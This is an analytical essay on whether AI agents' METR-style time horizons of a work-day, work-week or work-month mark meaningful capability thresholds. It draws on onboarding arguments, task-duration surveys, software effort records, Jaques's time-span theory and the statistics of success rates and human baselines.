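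These are larger pieces of programming than most of METR's tasks, but they are not obviously more important. A 20-hour stargazing program takes longer than the eight-hour trading task in the table and arguably requires less specialised knowledge. METR argued that agents below the 20-hour level were unlikely to be dangerous, but it based this on their reliability and the need for human review, and did not identify anything that begins at 40 hours.

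The main reasons to choose a work-week are therefore that it is familiar and falls conveniently between a day and a month, which are good enough reasons for a label. A company might also choose about 40 hours as a trigger because it needs time to prepare before its models reach a work-month. That trigger would be only as well justified as the work-month boundary.

### Work-month: what a one-month system could build

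Kwa and colleagues wanted to forecast when AI might be able to produce large economic value or take catastrophic actions on its own. They chose a work-month for two reasons. The first comes from Ngo's t-AGI scale. They write that a one-month AGI would necessarily outperform people at valuable work such as writing large software applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries.

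"Necessarily" is too strong, even under Ngo's own definition. A one-month AGI has to beat most experts on *most* cognitive tasks that they have a month to do, so it could be worse than people at founding startups and still qualify. It is also compared with what experts would achieve in that month. Few could write a good operating system in 167 hours, so an AI could beat most of them without producing one that people would use.

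Kwa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are forecasting performance on software tasks, not a one-month AGI. They argue that a system with a work-month time horizon could still be quite general because AI abilities in different areas have tended to improve together. But if time horizons for visual computer use remained 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, an agent with a work-month horizon in software would have a horizon of only about two to four hours in visual computer use. Running a startup involves much work outside software, and an agent could be limited by whichever part it does worst.

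Task length is a poor guide to some kinds of achievement. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, while Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and asks whether Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. Ngo's examples have a similar problem. Writing a large application and making a scientific discovery may both take a month, but a programmer usually knows what the finished application should do, while a scientist may not know what a solution would look like. An agent could reach a work-month on METR's tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and still be unable to make scientific discoveries.

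Kwa and colleagues' conclusion is more cautious than their first reason. They say they cannot rule out that a system capable of one-month tasks, even with 50% reliability, would transform society. That makes a work-month a sensible point at which to worry, but it doesn't show that such a system would transform society.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Redwood Research thought that even AI that could do one-month tasks with 80% reliability would probably still be some way from fully automating AI research. The gap between that level and automating research engineering, the work of building and running experiments, might turn out to be small. But that would probably be because research engineering was surprisingly easy to automate, which would leave a larger gap between automating it and automating the rest of research.

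### The onboarding argument

Kwa and colleagues' second reason concerns context. It is the only argument for any of the three durations that explains why something new might begin there. It can be set out in five steps:

1. New employees begin to produce economic value after about a month.
2. They can do so because they have spent that month acquiring context.
3. An AI with a work-month time horizon can do what a person does in a month of work.
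4. So it could acquire context as a new employee does.
5. So it could complete tasks that depend on context as well as tasks that do not.

If this is right, agents below a work-month are mostly limited to self-contained tasks, while agents above it can learn a job and do the rest of the work.

The 167-hour figure makes the first step look more precise than it is. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues cite a human-resources magazine article for the claim that onboarding can last "from a few weeks to more than a year". They add that employees often start producing value about midway through. That midpoint is 60 working hours for a three-week onboarding and 1,000 for a year-long one. The table converts different starting points into thresholds and shows how each would change the forecast arrival date.

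| When a new hire begins to produce value | Threshold | Arrival compared with a work-month, at 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1.5 weeks | 60 hours | 5 months earlier | 10 months earlier |
| After 1 month | 167 hours | – | – |
| After 3 months | 500 hours | 6 months later | 11 months later |
| After 6 months | 1,000 hours | 9 months later | 18 months later |

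A three-month ramp-up, for example, moves the threshold to about 500 hours. The thresholds span a 17-fold range, and there is no obvious reason to prefer the one-month row. Kwa and colleagues write elsewhere that junior software engineers often need "weeks" before they contribute, which fits either of the first two rows. A threshold based on onboarding should therefore be tied to a specific job and use that job's ramp-up time.

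Time in a job also overstates the time spent acquiring context. New employees attend general training, wait for access to computer systems and do small tasks that teach them little. If only half of a three-month ramp-up goes into learning the project and the organisation, 250 hours would be a better estimate than 500.

A 50% success rate also weakens the third step, since an agent exactly at the threshold would fail half of its month-long tasks. This may matter less for onboarding than for ordinary work. A company has to train each new employee separately, but if one agent learns a project, the company may be able to give that agent's notes to many others.

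### What METR's contractors and maintainers show

The comparison between contractors and maintainers is the paper's only direct evidence about the effect of missing context. Kwa and colleagues had times from both groups for four fixes in METR's code repository. Maintainers scored the contractors' work as they would a colleague's. A score of 1 meant they could accept it as it was, 0.75 that it had small blemishes but was acceptable, and 0.25 that it needed minor changes first.

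| Fix | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a step that fails because of a missing file or folder | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Complete one half of a two-part problem | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

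The contractor who did the third fix worked on a slightly different version of it.

The extra time varies much less than the ratio, from 64 to 93 minutes. Newcomers may therefore spend a roughly fixed amount of time finding their way around and then work at close to normal speed.

The two interpretations imply very different time horizons for longer work. Suppose an agent must do what a maintainer does in an eight-hour day. If missing context multiplies the time by 5 to 18, the agent needs a time horizon of 40 to 144 hours, or between a work-week and most of a work-month. If missing context adds about an hour and a half, the agent needs a time horizon of only 9.5 hours.

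Four fixes that took maintainers 5 or 20 minutes cannot show whether contractors need a fixed amount of extra time or a multiple of the maintainer's time. Another fix took a maintainer 235 minutes, but METR has no contractor time for it. A contractor would need about five hours if the extra time is fixed, or 20 to 70 hours if the ratios from the four fixes hold. Even one or two timed contractor attempts at fixes of that size would have helped distinguish between these possibilities.

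Context explains only part of the difference. In a reply to METR's paper, the machine-learning researcher Samuel Albanie suggested that METR had probably selected its staff for being good at this kind of task. But the contractor's fix for the weighting problem took 113 minutes and still needed changes, so the ratio for an acceptable fix would be higher than 5.5.

For the onboarding argument, the important result is that contractors could do this work at all. They had not spent a month at METR, yet three of the four produced acceptable fixes within about an hour and a half. They acquired the context they needed as part of the task. A better rule than a single cut-off is therefore

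time horizon needed ≈ time to acquire the necessary context + time to do the work

The first term may be an hour for a small fix in a modest repository, or several months for a job that depends on knowing a large codebase, the organisation's priorities and the people involved. As time horizons grow, agents should be able to take on work that needs more context, without first reaching a general ability at 167 hours.

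Kwa and colleagues also gave these problems, along with two others from the repository, to three models from 2024. The models did worse than maintainers' times would predict, but their results were consistent with contractors' times. In about 30 attempts, the models failed to add the comments, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. Newer models would probably do better, but the result supports treating an agent as a newcomer who must take time to learn the context for each task.

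### Whether a human month is the right measure for a model

The fourth step assumes that a model would acquire context roughly as people do. Kwa and colleagues found signs that it would not. Contractors often did not know the repository's tools and methods, and one asked what DVC (a program for managing data) was. The models already knew about such things but had trouble with the larger context of the codebase. A model therefore starts with some of the knowledge that a person gains during onboarding, but may find other parts of onboarding harder.

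Albanie thinks the human month could be far too long, because people acquire context slowly, by reading and talking, while models can take in large amounts of text quickly. At the time of METR's paper, agents usually did not get the information that staff had, such as emails, chat threads, future plans, conversation transcripts and the history of earlier work. Albanie called this unused information a "context overhang" and predicted that agents would gain most of the benefits of onboarding once companies supplied it. An agent might even learn more than an employee could by reading 100 relevant repositories and 10,000 emails.

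If so, access to information could matter more than time horizon. A company that withheld its emails for security reasons might find an agent with a work-month time horizon useless. Another company that shared its emails might get good results from an agent with a much shorter time horizon, and a threshold based on human onboarding would come too late for it.

Albanie's argument is strongest for context that people have written down. A reader of *Clarifying and predicting AGI* argued that some understanding does not come from reading. The reader imagined giving a skilled tinkerer a machine unlike anything described on the internet. After weeks of taking it apart and modifying it, the tinkerer would understand it well enough to answer new questions about it in a second. The reader believed that knowledge stored in a model's trained parameters can do things that text in its prompt cannot, and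 doubted that any amount of prompt text could make GPT-2 into the much more capable GPT-3.

Ngo replied that the framework already accounts for this kind of learning. If people need a month of research to understand something, the task is a one-month task, and it is unfair to expect an AI to match the quick answers an expert can give after that month. This is a reasonable defence of t-AGI but not of the onboarding argument, because an employer wants the employee's quick, informed answers in the second month and needs to know whether an agent can acquire the understanding behind them.

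### Whether self-contained tasks test the ability to absorb context

A more basic problem with inferring learning on the job from a measured time horizon is that METR's tasks need little context. Kwa and colleagues illustrate such context with the example of a maintainer who remembers similar bugs, knows where to look in the code and understands whether the organisation would prefer a quick repair or a thorough one. An agent could reach a time horizon of 167 hours on METR's tasks without having to learn how an organisation works.

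Long tasks do create some context as the agent works on them. An agent that has spent the equivalent of 100 human hours on a program must keep track of its earlier decisions, its failed attempts and the reasons for both. An agent that could not do this would probably fail most month-long tasks, even those that were self-contained at the start. Success on these tasks would therefore be evidence that the agent can build up knowledge of a project and use it later.

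But the agent would have created most of that knowledge itself, starting from instructions that contained everything it needed. New employees have to understand what other people built, often for reasons nobody recorded, and notice when they need to ask. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that models were poor at seeking out information. When models were told that documentation for an API was available, they typically guessed how the API worked and read the documentation only after an error. This evidence is old for this field, but it concerns an ability that self-contained tasks reward only occasionally.

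METR's suite also has no tasks in which an agent exchanges messages with a person, although the January note points out that most months-long human work requires collaboration. According to the note, a three-year time horizon could mean that an agent can replace someone on a three-year project if it gets the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do that person's job with no help. METR's tasks cannot distinguish between the two, and the note calls speculation about the effects of months-long time horizons "fraught".

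A more direct test would put an agent into an unfamiliar codebase or organisation and give it a series of real tasks. Researchers could compare its first and last results with those of newcomers and established staff, with and without access to the records that employees use. Albanie has called for something similar, a detailed study of how much time people spend on onboarding and how much on the tasks themselves. An organisation that wants to know when an agent can learn a job should run this kind of test, because an agent might pass it well before reaching 167 hours on self-contained tasks, or still fail it long afterwards.

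## Checking the cut-off against how human work is divided

A work-day, work-week or work-month would be a better boundary if human work came in pieces of about that length. For example, tasks might cluster just below the boundary, or people might organise longer tasks differently. Worker surveys, office observation and software company records give some idea of how long pieces of work last, though nobody collected them to test such a boundary.

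### How long tasks take

O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations. It records how often workers do these tasks but not how long they take each time. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that other public datasets lack this information too. The paper distinguishes a task from an instance of it. "Write fiction or nonfiction prose" is a task in O\*NET, and writing the third chapter of a particular novel is one instance. METR's human times are for instances.

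How often people do a task limits how long each instance can be. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues allow seven hours a day for all the tasks in a job, and estimate that dental hygienists clean deposits from teeth about six times a day, so one cleaning can take at most 70 minutes on average. A dental hygienist may rarely do a single piece of work that lasts half a day, even over a thirty-year career.

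The most useful data on instances come from a survey by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They asked people with experience in an occupation how long specific examples of its tasks would take, for 12,078 examples of 6,648 O\*NET tasks. The median was 2.75 hours. A tenth of the examples took half an hour or less, and a tenth took 25 hours or more. About 1% took more than five days. These appear to be 24-hour days, because the paper's chart marks eight hours and one day separately. Five days would then be 120 hours, or three 40-hour work-weeks.

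The table uses these percentiles to estimate roughly how many tasks exceed each threshold. It assumes that, above the median, durations follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale that matches the reported median and 90th percentile.

| Threshold | Estimated share of tasks that take longer |
|---|---|
| Work-day (8 hours) | 27% |
| Work-week (40 hours) | 6% |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 1% or less |

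Tasks longer than a work-day are therefore fairly common, while those longer than a work-month are very rare. The curve is assumed to be smooth, so it cannot show whether tasks cluster at eight hours.

Long tasks take up more of people's time than their number suggests. The mean task took 10.6 hours, nearly four times the median. The longest tenth took at least 25 hours each, so they account for at least 2.5 of those 10.6 hours, or about a quarter. Their share of working time would be the same if people did every task equally often, but people probably do the long ones less often.

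The survey also leaves out much of the work that takes longest. Mertens and colleagues had GPT-5 write the examples, each about 150 words long, and kept only those that someone could complete from the description alone by producing text. They excluded work that requires opening files or repeated exchanges with other people. The share of real tasks that take a month could therefore be higher than 1%.

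Averages differ greatly between types of job. The numbers of examples in the next table are approximate, because the paper gives only the number of ratings of AI answers, and each example has about five ratings.

| Type of job | Mean length of a task | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | 1.3 hours | 210 |
| Office and administrative support | 3.2 hours | 1,140 |
| Teaching and library work | 7.5 hours | 1,210 |
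| Legal | 10.1 hours | 120 |
| Management | 16.8 hours | 1,300 |
| Computing and mathematics | 20.2 hours | 1,150 |
| Architecture and engineering | 21.3 hours | 550 |

An eight-hour boundary is six times the length of the average task in healthcare support but less than half the average in computing, so if work has a natural unit, it varies by occupation.

An organisation could try to place its own tasks on this scale by asking a language model how long each one takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this and found that the answers, combined with how often people do the tasks, added up to more hours than people work. They then had GPT-5.2 judge only which of two tasks takes longer, and used the frequencies and the seven-hour limit to turn the rankings into hours for 876 occupations. In the five occupations they checked, the rankings correlated moderately with those of workers (0.50 to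 0.66). The hours are less certain, because the method deliberately makes the gap between an occupation's longest and shortest tasks as wide as the other constraints allow.

Tamkin and McCrory's earlier estimates, from 2025, came from a language model that read real conversations with Claude and estimated how long the same work would have taken a person without AI. They cover only work that people bring to a chatbot, and one conversation may include several O\*NET tasks. The two sets of estimates still rank tasks in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.54.

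### Working hours and elapsed time

Few office workers spend eight hours on one thing without a break. In *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), Mark, Gonzalez and Harris followed 24 managers, analysts and software developers at an outsourcing company for more than 700 hours in total. They grouped phone calls, emails and other events by the project or purpose they served. On average, people spent 11 minutes and 4 seconds on one project before switching to another or being interrupted. The standard deviation was 18 minutes, so a few long stretches probably raised the average above the median.

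At that average, eight hours of work on one project would take 43 separate stretches. Interruptions ended 57% of the stretches. People resumed 77% of the interrupted work on the same day, after about 25 minutes and work on an average of more than two other projects. Projects ranged in length from fixing a client's problem to introducing a quality programme over several months.

The length of a stretch also depends on what counts as a switch. In an earlier study, Mark's team treated each call or document as a separate event, and stretches averaged three minutes. Columbia Magazine's interview with Mark, *Can't Concentrate?*, gives the time between switches as 2.5 minutes in 2004 and 45 seconds in 2022, a drop of 70%. Office projects presumably did not shrink that much over the same period, so how long people concentrate is a poor measure of how much work a project contains.

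Software companies' records are more useful because they give the hours of effort for each task. Jones and Cullum (2019), in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*, examined about 10,000 tasks from one British company, Software in Partnership (SiP), where 22 developers worked between 2004 and 2014. Jones, who analysed the data, had expected most tasks to take a day or more and to involve several developers, but he was wrong about both. About 86% of tasks had a single developer, and they took anywhere from under an hour to hundreds of hours.

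Calendar dates can differ greatly from hours worked. One of the first tasks in the SiP data, a small change to a screen that displays messages, took 1.75 hours of work but is recorded as starting on 26 February 2004 and finishing on 11 January 2005. Someone may have closed the record late, but even accurate dates can mislead. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) describes a piece of work that took 81 minutes on one day and 131 minutes on the next, so about three and a half hours of effort occupied two days. Its data cover 61,817 tasks in 45 software projects, with 203,621 entries in developers' time logs, or about 3.3 sessions per task. William Nichols, who collected the data, considers dates a poor measure of effort on small tasks because people usually do them in short bursts over several days. Logged hours are therefore a better basis than ticket dates for deciding whether a company's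 tasks fit a work-day or work-week threshold.

Even logged hours can show a division at one day that isn't in the work itself. SiP staff had to account for seven hours every day. The first ten estimates in the data are 14, 7, 0.7, 0.7, 3.5, 7, 7, 7, 1.4 and 1.75 hours, all simple multiples or fractions of a seven-hour day. A large cluster of tasks at seven hours would mostly reflect the developers' habit of estimating in days. Jones and Cullum note that staff also rounded the actual hours, which they usually entered at the end of the day.

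Estimates are especially unreliable for long tasks. At SiP, tasks that developers expected to take one hour took a geometric mean of 1.1 hours, but those they expected to take 100 hours (two and a half work-weeks) took only 38, which is less than one work-week. If the people who answered Mertens and colleagues' survey made similar errors, the true share of tasks longer than a work-week is smaller than their answers imply.

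The length of a recorded task also depends on when a manager stopped dividing the work. SiP entered large requests as placeholders with a rough estimate. If the client wanted to go ahead, staff usually analysed the request and replaced it with several smaller tasks, but occasionally the client approved the placeholder as it was. The same request could therefore appear in the data as one task of several hundred hours or as many short ones.

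### Whether a month of work is one task

METR does not count a thousand short problems as one long task. The same rule applies to any work that splits trivially into independent pieces, such as searching ten million words of text for particular passages. Most month-long work is harder to classify. Dividing up the work of building an online shop takes thought, so it is not trivial, but software teams do it routinely.

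Cotra argues in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that longer pieces of work are easier to divide.

| Length of the work | Cotra's example | How well it divides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Finding out why a test fails | Hardly at all, because each step depends on everything before it |
| 8 hours | Writing a simple browser game | Somewhat, but the parts keep affecting each other |
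| 1 month | Software with a checkout and an inventory panel | Fairly well, and a written design may help even a person working alone |
| Several years | A large project | Nearly always, and it should be divided among a team |

Cotra suspects that most software projects of many months are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If this is entirely true, agents that can consistently complete tasks of, say, 80 hours could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would spend their work-week as managers, dividing the current goal into parts. Others would complete the parts, and all would keep records good enough that no single agent had to understand the whole project.

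This argument implies a natural boundary somewhere between a work-day and a work-month. Agents need longer time horizons to take on larger projects up to that boundary, but beyond it they mainly need better organisation. Cotra offers 80 hours only as an illustration, and the right figure would depend on how closely the parts of a project affect each other. The boundary would also apply only to agents that succeed consistently. If a project consisted of six 80-hour tasks and failures were independent, an agent with an 80-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate would complete all six less than 2% of the time, and someone would have to find and repair the failed parts.

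People already divide long projects into many tasks. The 45 projects in the Jones and Nichols data, some of which lasted several years, have an average of nearly 1,400 recorded tasks each. But Nichols says the records do not include what the product was for, what counted as finished, or why a plan changed. The teams relied on already knowing these things, so they could manage without writing them down. When work departed from the plan, they reordered the tasks or reassigned them.

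Cotra expects the same difficulty for agents. People on a project benefit from understanding the bigger picture, which their task lists do not fully capture. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. In that case, an agent would need a two-month time horizon to manage a project made up of much shorter tasks. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could write far more documentation than a human team would.

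In mathematics, dividing up a project may be most of the work. One reader replied to Ngo's point about dividing projects longer than a year that finding the right division is often the hard part. The reader thought an AI that reasoned like an average mathematics undergraduate, but enormously faster, could probably do what a mathematician does in a year but not in fifty. Cotra allows a similar exception, suggesting that a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year before a breakthrough may be doing a real year-long task. The two positions are compatible if software teams usually know what kinds of parts they need and researchers often do not.

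If long work can be divided, the time it takes depends on how many people do it. Cotra's colleague Tom has proposed measuring difficulty by the time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need. Suppose an application takes one programmer 167 hours: 15 to design it, 35 for each of four parts, and 12 to put the parts together. Four programmers who each took one part could finish in 62 working hours (15 + 35 + 12) if they lost no time to coordination. Measured by the team's time, the application would take about a week and a half instead of a work-month.

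The choice has hardly mattered so far, because METR's tasks have ranged from one second to perhaps 20 hours, and a team would save little time on tasks that short. But it matters a great deal for a work-month threshold. If extra months of solo work add little difficulty, time horizons measured in solo time should start to grow faster than they have in the past. An agent could then go from a work-month to a work-year much sooner than 3.6 doublings at the past rate would take.

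METR points out that most months-long human work requires collaboration. Most SiP tasks had one developer, and Jones was surprised to find that a task's length did not appear to depend on the number of developers. These records seem to conflict with METR's point, but the company divided large requests before assigning them, so much of the collaboration would have taken place between tasks.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals often change during a project and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Most people who spend a month on a project consult others, adjust the goal and hand over parts of the work, so an agent that completes self-contained month-long tasks has shown that it can do something people seldom do.

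### Jaques's time-span of discretion

An older theory claims that human work does divide at fixed durations. Elliott Jaques developed it as a consultant to the Glacier Metal Company, a London manufacturer with recurring conflicts over pay. He wanted to measure the responsibility in any job, from machine operator to chief executive, on a single scale. He reasoned that responsibility consists of using judgement where instructions don't cover what to do, and that people with more responsibility work for longer before a superior checks the results. His measure, the time-span of discretion, is the length of the longest assignment in a job.

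To find a job's time-span, an analyst interviews the manager who assigns the work. Each task needs a stated objective, a start date and a target completion date, and its time-span is the interval between the two dates. If someone has five months to write a five-year plan, the task's time-span is five months. If that is the person's longest task, it sets the level of the job, however little of the working week it takes up.

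Many jobs have no long assignments, only routine work. For these, Jaques originally asked how long slightly poor work could continue before the manager would notice. Laner, Grossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, retell his example of a clerk who checks invoices. The manager first says it is impossible to name a normal rate, because some invoices take seconds and others an hour or more. The analyst then suggests different numbers until the manager settles on 30 to 35 a day. A clerk who checks 28 or 29 a day would be only 10 to 20 invoices behind after two weeks. The manager would need another week or two to be sure something was wrong, so the clerk's time-span is about four weeks.

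The clerk does not have a month-long task in METR's sense, because each invoice is a separate piece of work. Jaques measures elapsed time, during which a person may work on many other things, while METR measures hours of effort on one task. The two are easy to confuse because writers on Jaques sometimes call his measure a "time horizon" too.

Jaques believed that work falls naturally into seven levels, and that the kind of work changes at the same points everywhere. *Classification of Jobs into Levels of Work* (Jordan, Mills and colleagues, 1992) lists the time-spans that define these levels.

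| Level | Time-span | Doublings from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months or less | – |
| 2 | 1 year | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2 years | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5 years | 1.3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1.0 |
| 6 | 20 years | 1.0 |
| 7 | 50 years or more | 1.3 |

Jaques's lowest level covers assignments of up to three months. Someone who worked full-time on one assignment for that long would put in about 500 hours, so on this generous conversion the proposed thresholds of 8, 40 and 167 hours all fall inside the lowest level. If he was right about where work changes in kind, none of the three thresholds marks such a change.

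Jaques had several kinds of evidence that time-span measures responsibility. Time-span tends to increase with rank. People whose jobs have the same time-span name similar amounts as fair pay, even when the content of their jobs differs and apparently even in different countries. Irregular time-spans within an organisation tend to accompany conflict and dissatisfaction.

Later researchers have used the method widely. Gould's *Measuring Levels of Work in Academic Libraries* applied it to 37 professional and nonprofessional jobs in four libraries and found time-spans from two weeks to 18 months, with some overlap in levels. Craddock's *Introduction to Bibliography* counts 134 doctoral theses and 253 peer-reviewed articles on Jaques's theory of organisations, though its publisher is a society that promotes the theory.

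This evidence gives little support to the claim that work changes in kind at fixed points. Pay and rank would rise with time-span even if responsibility increased smoothly. Organisations have separate ranks, so almost anything that rises with rank will appear to rise in steps. From one year upwards, the boundaries follow the series 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, which many countries use for coins and banknotes because it is convenient. Natural changes in human work would be unlikely to fall on such round numbers every time, though this does not prove the boundaries are arbitrary.

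The measurements are also too imprecise to locate a sharp change. Laner and colleagues tested the method in industrial plants around San Francisco. They estimate that the rounding Jaques allowed amounts to an error of about 20% either way, and they often had difficulty being even that accurate. Analysts who studied the same jobs sometimes disagreed, especially about lower-paid work. Routine jobs are measured differently from jobs with several long assignments, so the result may be two or three scales joined together. A change in method could then look like a change in the kind of work.

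Their most serious objection is that a job's level depends on one extreme value, the length of its longest task. Jaques describes a plant manager whose longest tasks took two, three and five years. These tasks involved planning and new equipment, and were a small, intermittent part of the job. Laner and colleagues found no task longer than a year and a half in the actual running of a plant. If the planning work did not come up in the interview, the analyst would put the manager's time-span at 1.5 years instead of 5, a 70% error that would move the manager down at least one level.

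Managers also had trouble listing tasks. They described their subordinates' work as "to take care of maintenance" or "to deal with customers", and thought of it as a continuous flow that occasionally needed attention. The analyst had to persuade them to divide it into assignments with target dates. The interview therefore created some of the boundaries between tasks, much as managers created some of the tasks in SiP's records by dividing requests.

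Workers at Glacier refused to let time-span replace collective bargaining or the company's existing system for grading jobs, even on a trial basis. Laner and colleagues think one reason is that people expect pay to reflect skill, experience and physical effort as well as judgement. Opinions about fair pay varied widely among wage earners with the same time-span, which suggests that time-span measures only part of what makes a job demanding.

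They still judged the method valuable for managerial jobs, where they knew of no other way to compare levels of responsibility across organisations. For AI agents, the method is better suited to decisions about supervision than to defining levels of ability. A company deciding how long an agent may work between reviews could ask, as Jaques asked managers, how long slightly poor work would continue before anyone noticed. The answer may be several weeks even if each of the agent's tasks would take a person less than an hour.

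## Specifying a threshold and judging whether a model has crossed it

Human work does not divide neatly at 8, 40 or 167 hours, so the meaning of a threshold at one of these durations depends on how it is defined. "A work-month" alone doesn't specify the success rate, the tasks, or whose working time counts. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% success, which is longer than a work-day, but its horizon at 80% success was far shorter than one. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the 50% figure fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, which is less than a work-day. Whether the model "can do day-long tasks" therefore depends on the success rate and the tasks used.

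### Choosing a success rate

If an agent's 50% time horizon is five times as long as its 80% time horizon, which is the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found, the slope β in METR's formula is log 4/log 5, or about 0.86. The formula then gives the time horizon at any other success rate. Each column of the table describes one agent.

| Success rate | Agent at a work-day | Agent at a work-week | Agent at a work-month |
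|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 40 hours | 167 hours |
| 80% | 1.6 hours | 8 hours | 33 hours |
| 90% | 37 minutes | 3.1 hours | 13 hours |
| 98% | 5 minutes | 26 minutes | 1.8 hours |

An agent that has just reached a work-month at 50% success is still short of a work-week at 80%. A work-week at 50% and a work-day at 80% describe the same agent, so two organisations could use different names for the same threshold, or the same name for different thresholds. A work-month at 80% requires a 50% time horizon of about 835 hours. That is 2.3 doublings beyond a work-month at 50%, which take 8 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and 16 months if it doubles every seven.

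METR reads the 80% time horizon off the same curve as the 50% one, so it is not a separate measurement of reliability. If an agent improves only on the hardest tasks, the curve becomes flatter and the 80% time horizon can fall, even though the agent does no worse on any task. METR's January note calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

A model's 50% time horizon can fall when the model gets better at short tasks. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the curve METR fits. METR tested the effect by changing the Opus 4.6 data so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes succeeded. The resulting hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% time horizon was 9 hours instead of 12, while its 80% time horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The real model would therefore cross a 10-hour threshold for the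 50% time horizon that the better model would not reach.

In its March note, METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% time horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gives all models the same slope. If models do share a slope, the 80% time horizon is the same fraction of the 50% time horizon for every model, so a threshold on the 80% time horizon is equivalent to a higher threshold on the 50% time horizon.

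A 50% success rate is the more practical threshold for labels and tracking progress, because most published figures use it and it depends less on the shape of the curve. A manager who wants to hand over work needs a higher success rate, but would learn more by testing the agent on that work than by reading the 80% point off METR's curve. For misuse, even 50% may be too strict, since an attacker can discard failed attempts and needs only one success.

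### Why a 99% threshold is out of reach

A 99% time horizon would be useful for work in which failures have serious consequences, but measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of durations, according to METR's January note. METR's whole suite had only 228 tasks in early 2026. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 different tasks in a row (0.99^300), so a perfect score on 300 tasks is good evidence that its success rate is above 99%. A perfect score on 20 tasks is much weaker evidence, because an agent with a 95% success rate would achieve it more than a third of the time.

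The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them are broken or unfairly scored, no agent can score above 98%, and every agent's 99% time horizon comes out as zero. The tasks must also include whatever would make the agent fail in real use, which is hard when failures are rare and come from unusual circumstances. METR adds on its web page that the tasks would need to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long humans take. Extending the fivefold-gap curve gives an agent at a work-month a 99% time horizon of 48 minutes, but that figure is unsuitable for a policy because it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve in a region where METR knows the shape fits badly.

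### Choosing whose time counts

METR's baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR asks them to work as fast as they can, but the January note acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If those engineers take half as long, a task that takes a baseliner a work-month takes them half a work-month. An agent that has just reached a work-month by the baseliners' standard would then need one more doubling to reach it by theirs. Familiarity with the project can matter even more, as METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers showed.

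METR leaves failed attempts out of its estimates of how long tasks take humans, because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. If one baseliner finishes a task in six hours and another gives up after eight, METR records six hours, although the second person would have needed more than eight. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data and finds that taking failed attempts into account raises models' time horizons by 28–47%, so a 40-hour horizon would become 51 to 59 hours.

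The type of average also matters, because human times would be about 25% longer with the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean. METR's January note says consistency matters most in such choices, which is right for measuring a trend. But a threshold is a fixed number of hours, so a consistent choice can still lead to the wrong judgment about whether a model has crossed it.

Human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual baseliner attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but not among the longest ones, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be those whose times came out too long by chance. The best models' time horizons are therefore probably too high. In the March note, METR's rough correction lowers them by about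 30%, though the right reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. A simpler check, treating every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours long, lowers recent models' time horizons by 10–15%.

An error shared by all the human times is worse, because it does not cancel. ErnestScribbler calculated that if every human time were off by as much as one baseliner typically differs from another, time horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured time horizon of one work-week could then really be anything from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the times by the same number does not change the rate of growth. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a possible bias that remains untested.

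### Comparing agents with people's success rates

A threshold at 50% says nothing about how often people succeed, and METR's own baseliners would miss a work-day threshold by a wide margin. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes measuring the longest task length at which an AI model is still more reliable than the baseliners. On METR's curves, it is the point where the two lines cross:

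log t\* = (β_A log h_A − β_H log h_H)/(β_A − β_H)

Here h_A and β_A are the agent's 50% time horizon and slope, and h_H and β_H are those of the baseliners. The post puts the crossing point for GPT-5 at 4.5 hours, about twice the model's 50% time horizon of 2.3 hours. It also reports a 22% success rate for the baseliners at 16 hours. These figures and the baseliners' 1.5-hour time horizon are enough to reconstruct both curves.

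| Human time of the task | METR's baseliners | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55% | 67% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |
| 40 hours | 15% | 8% |
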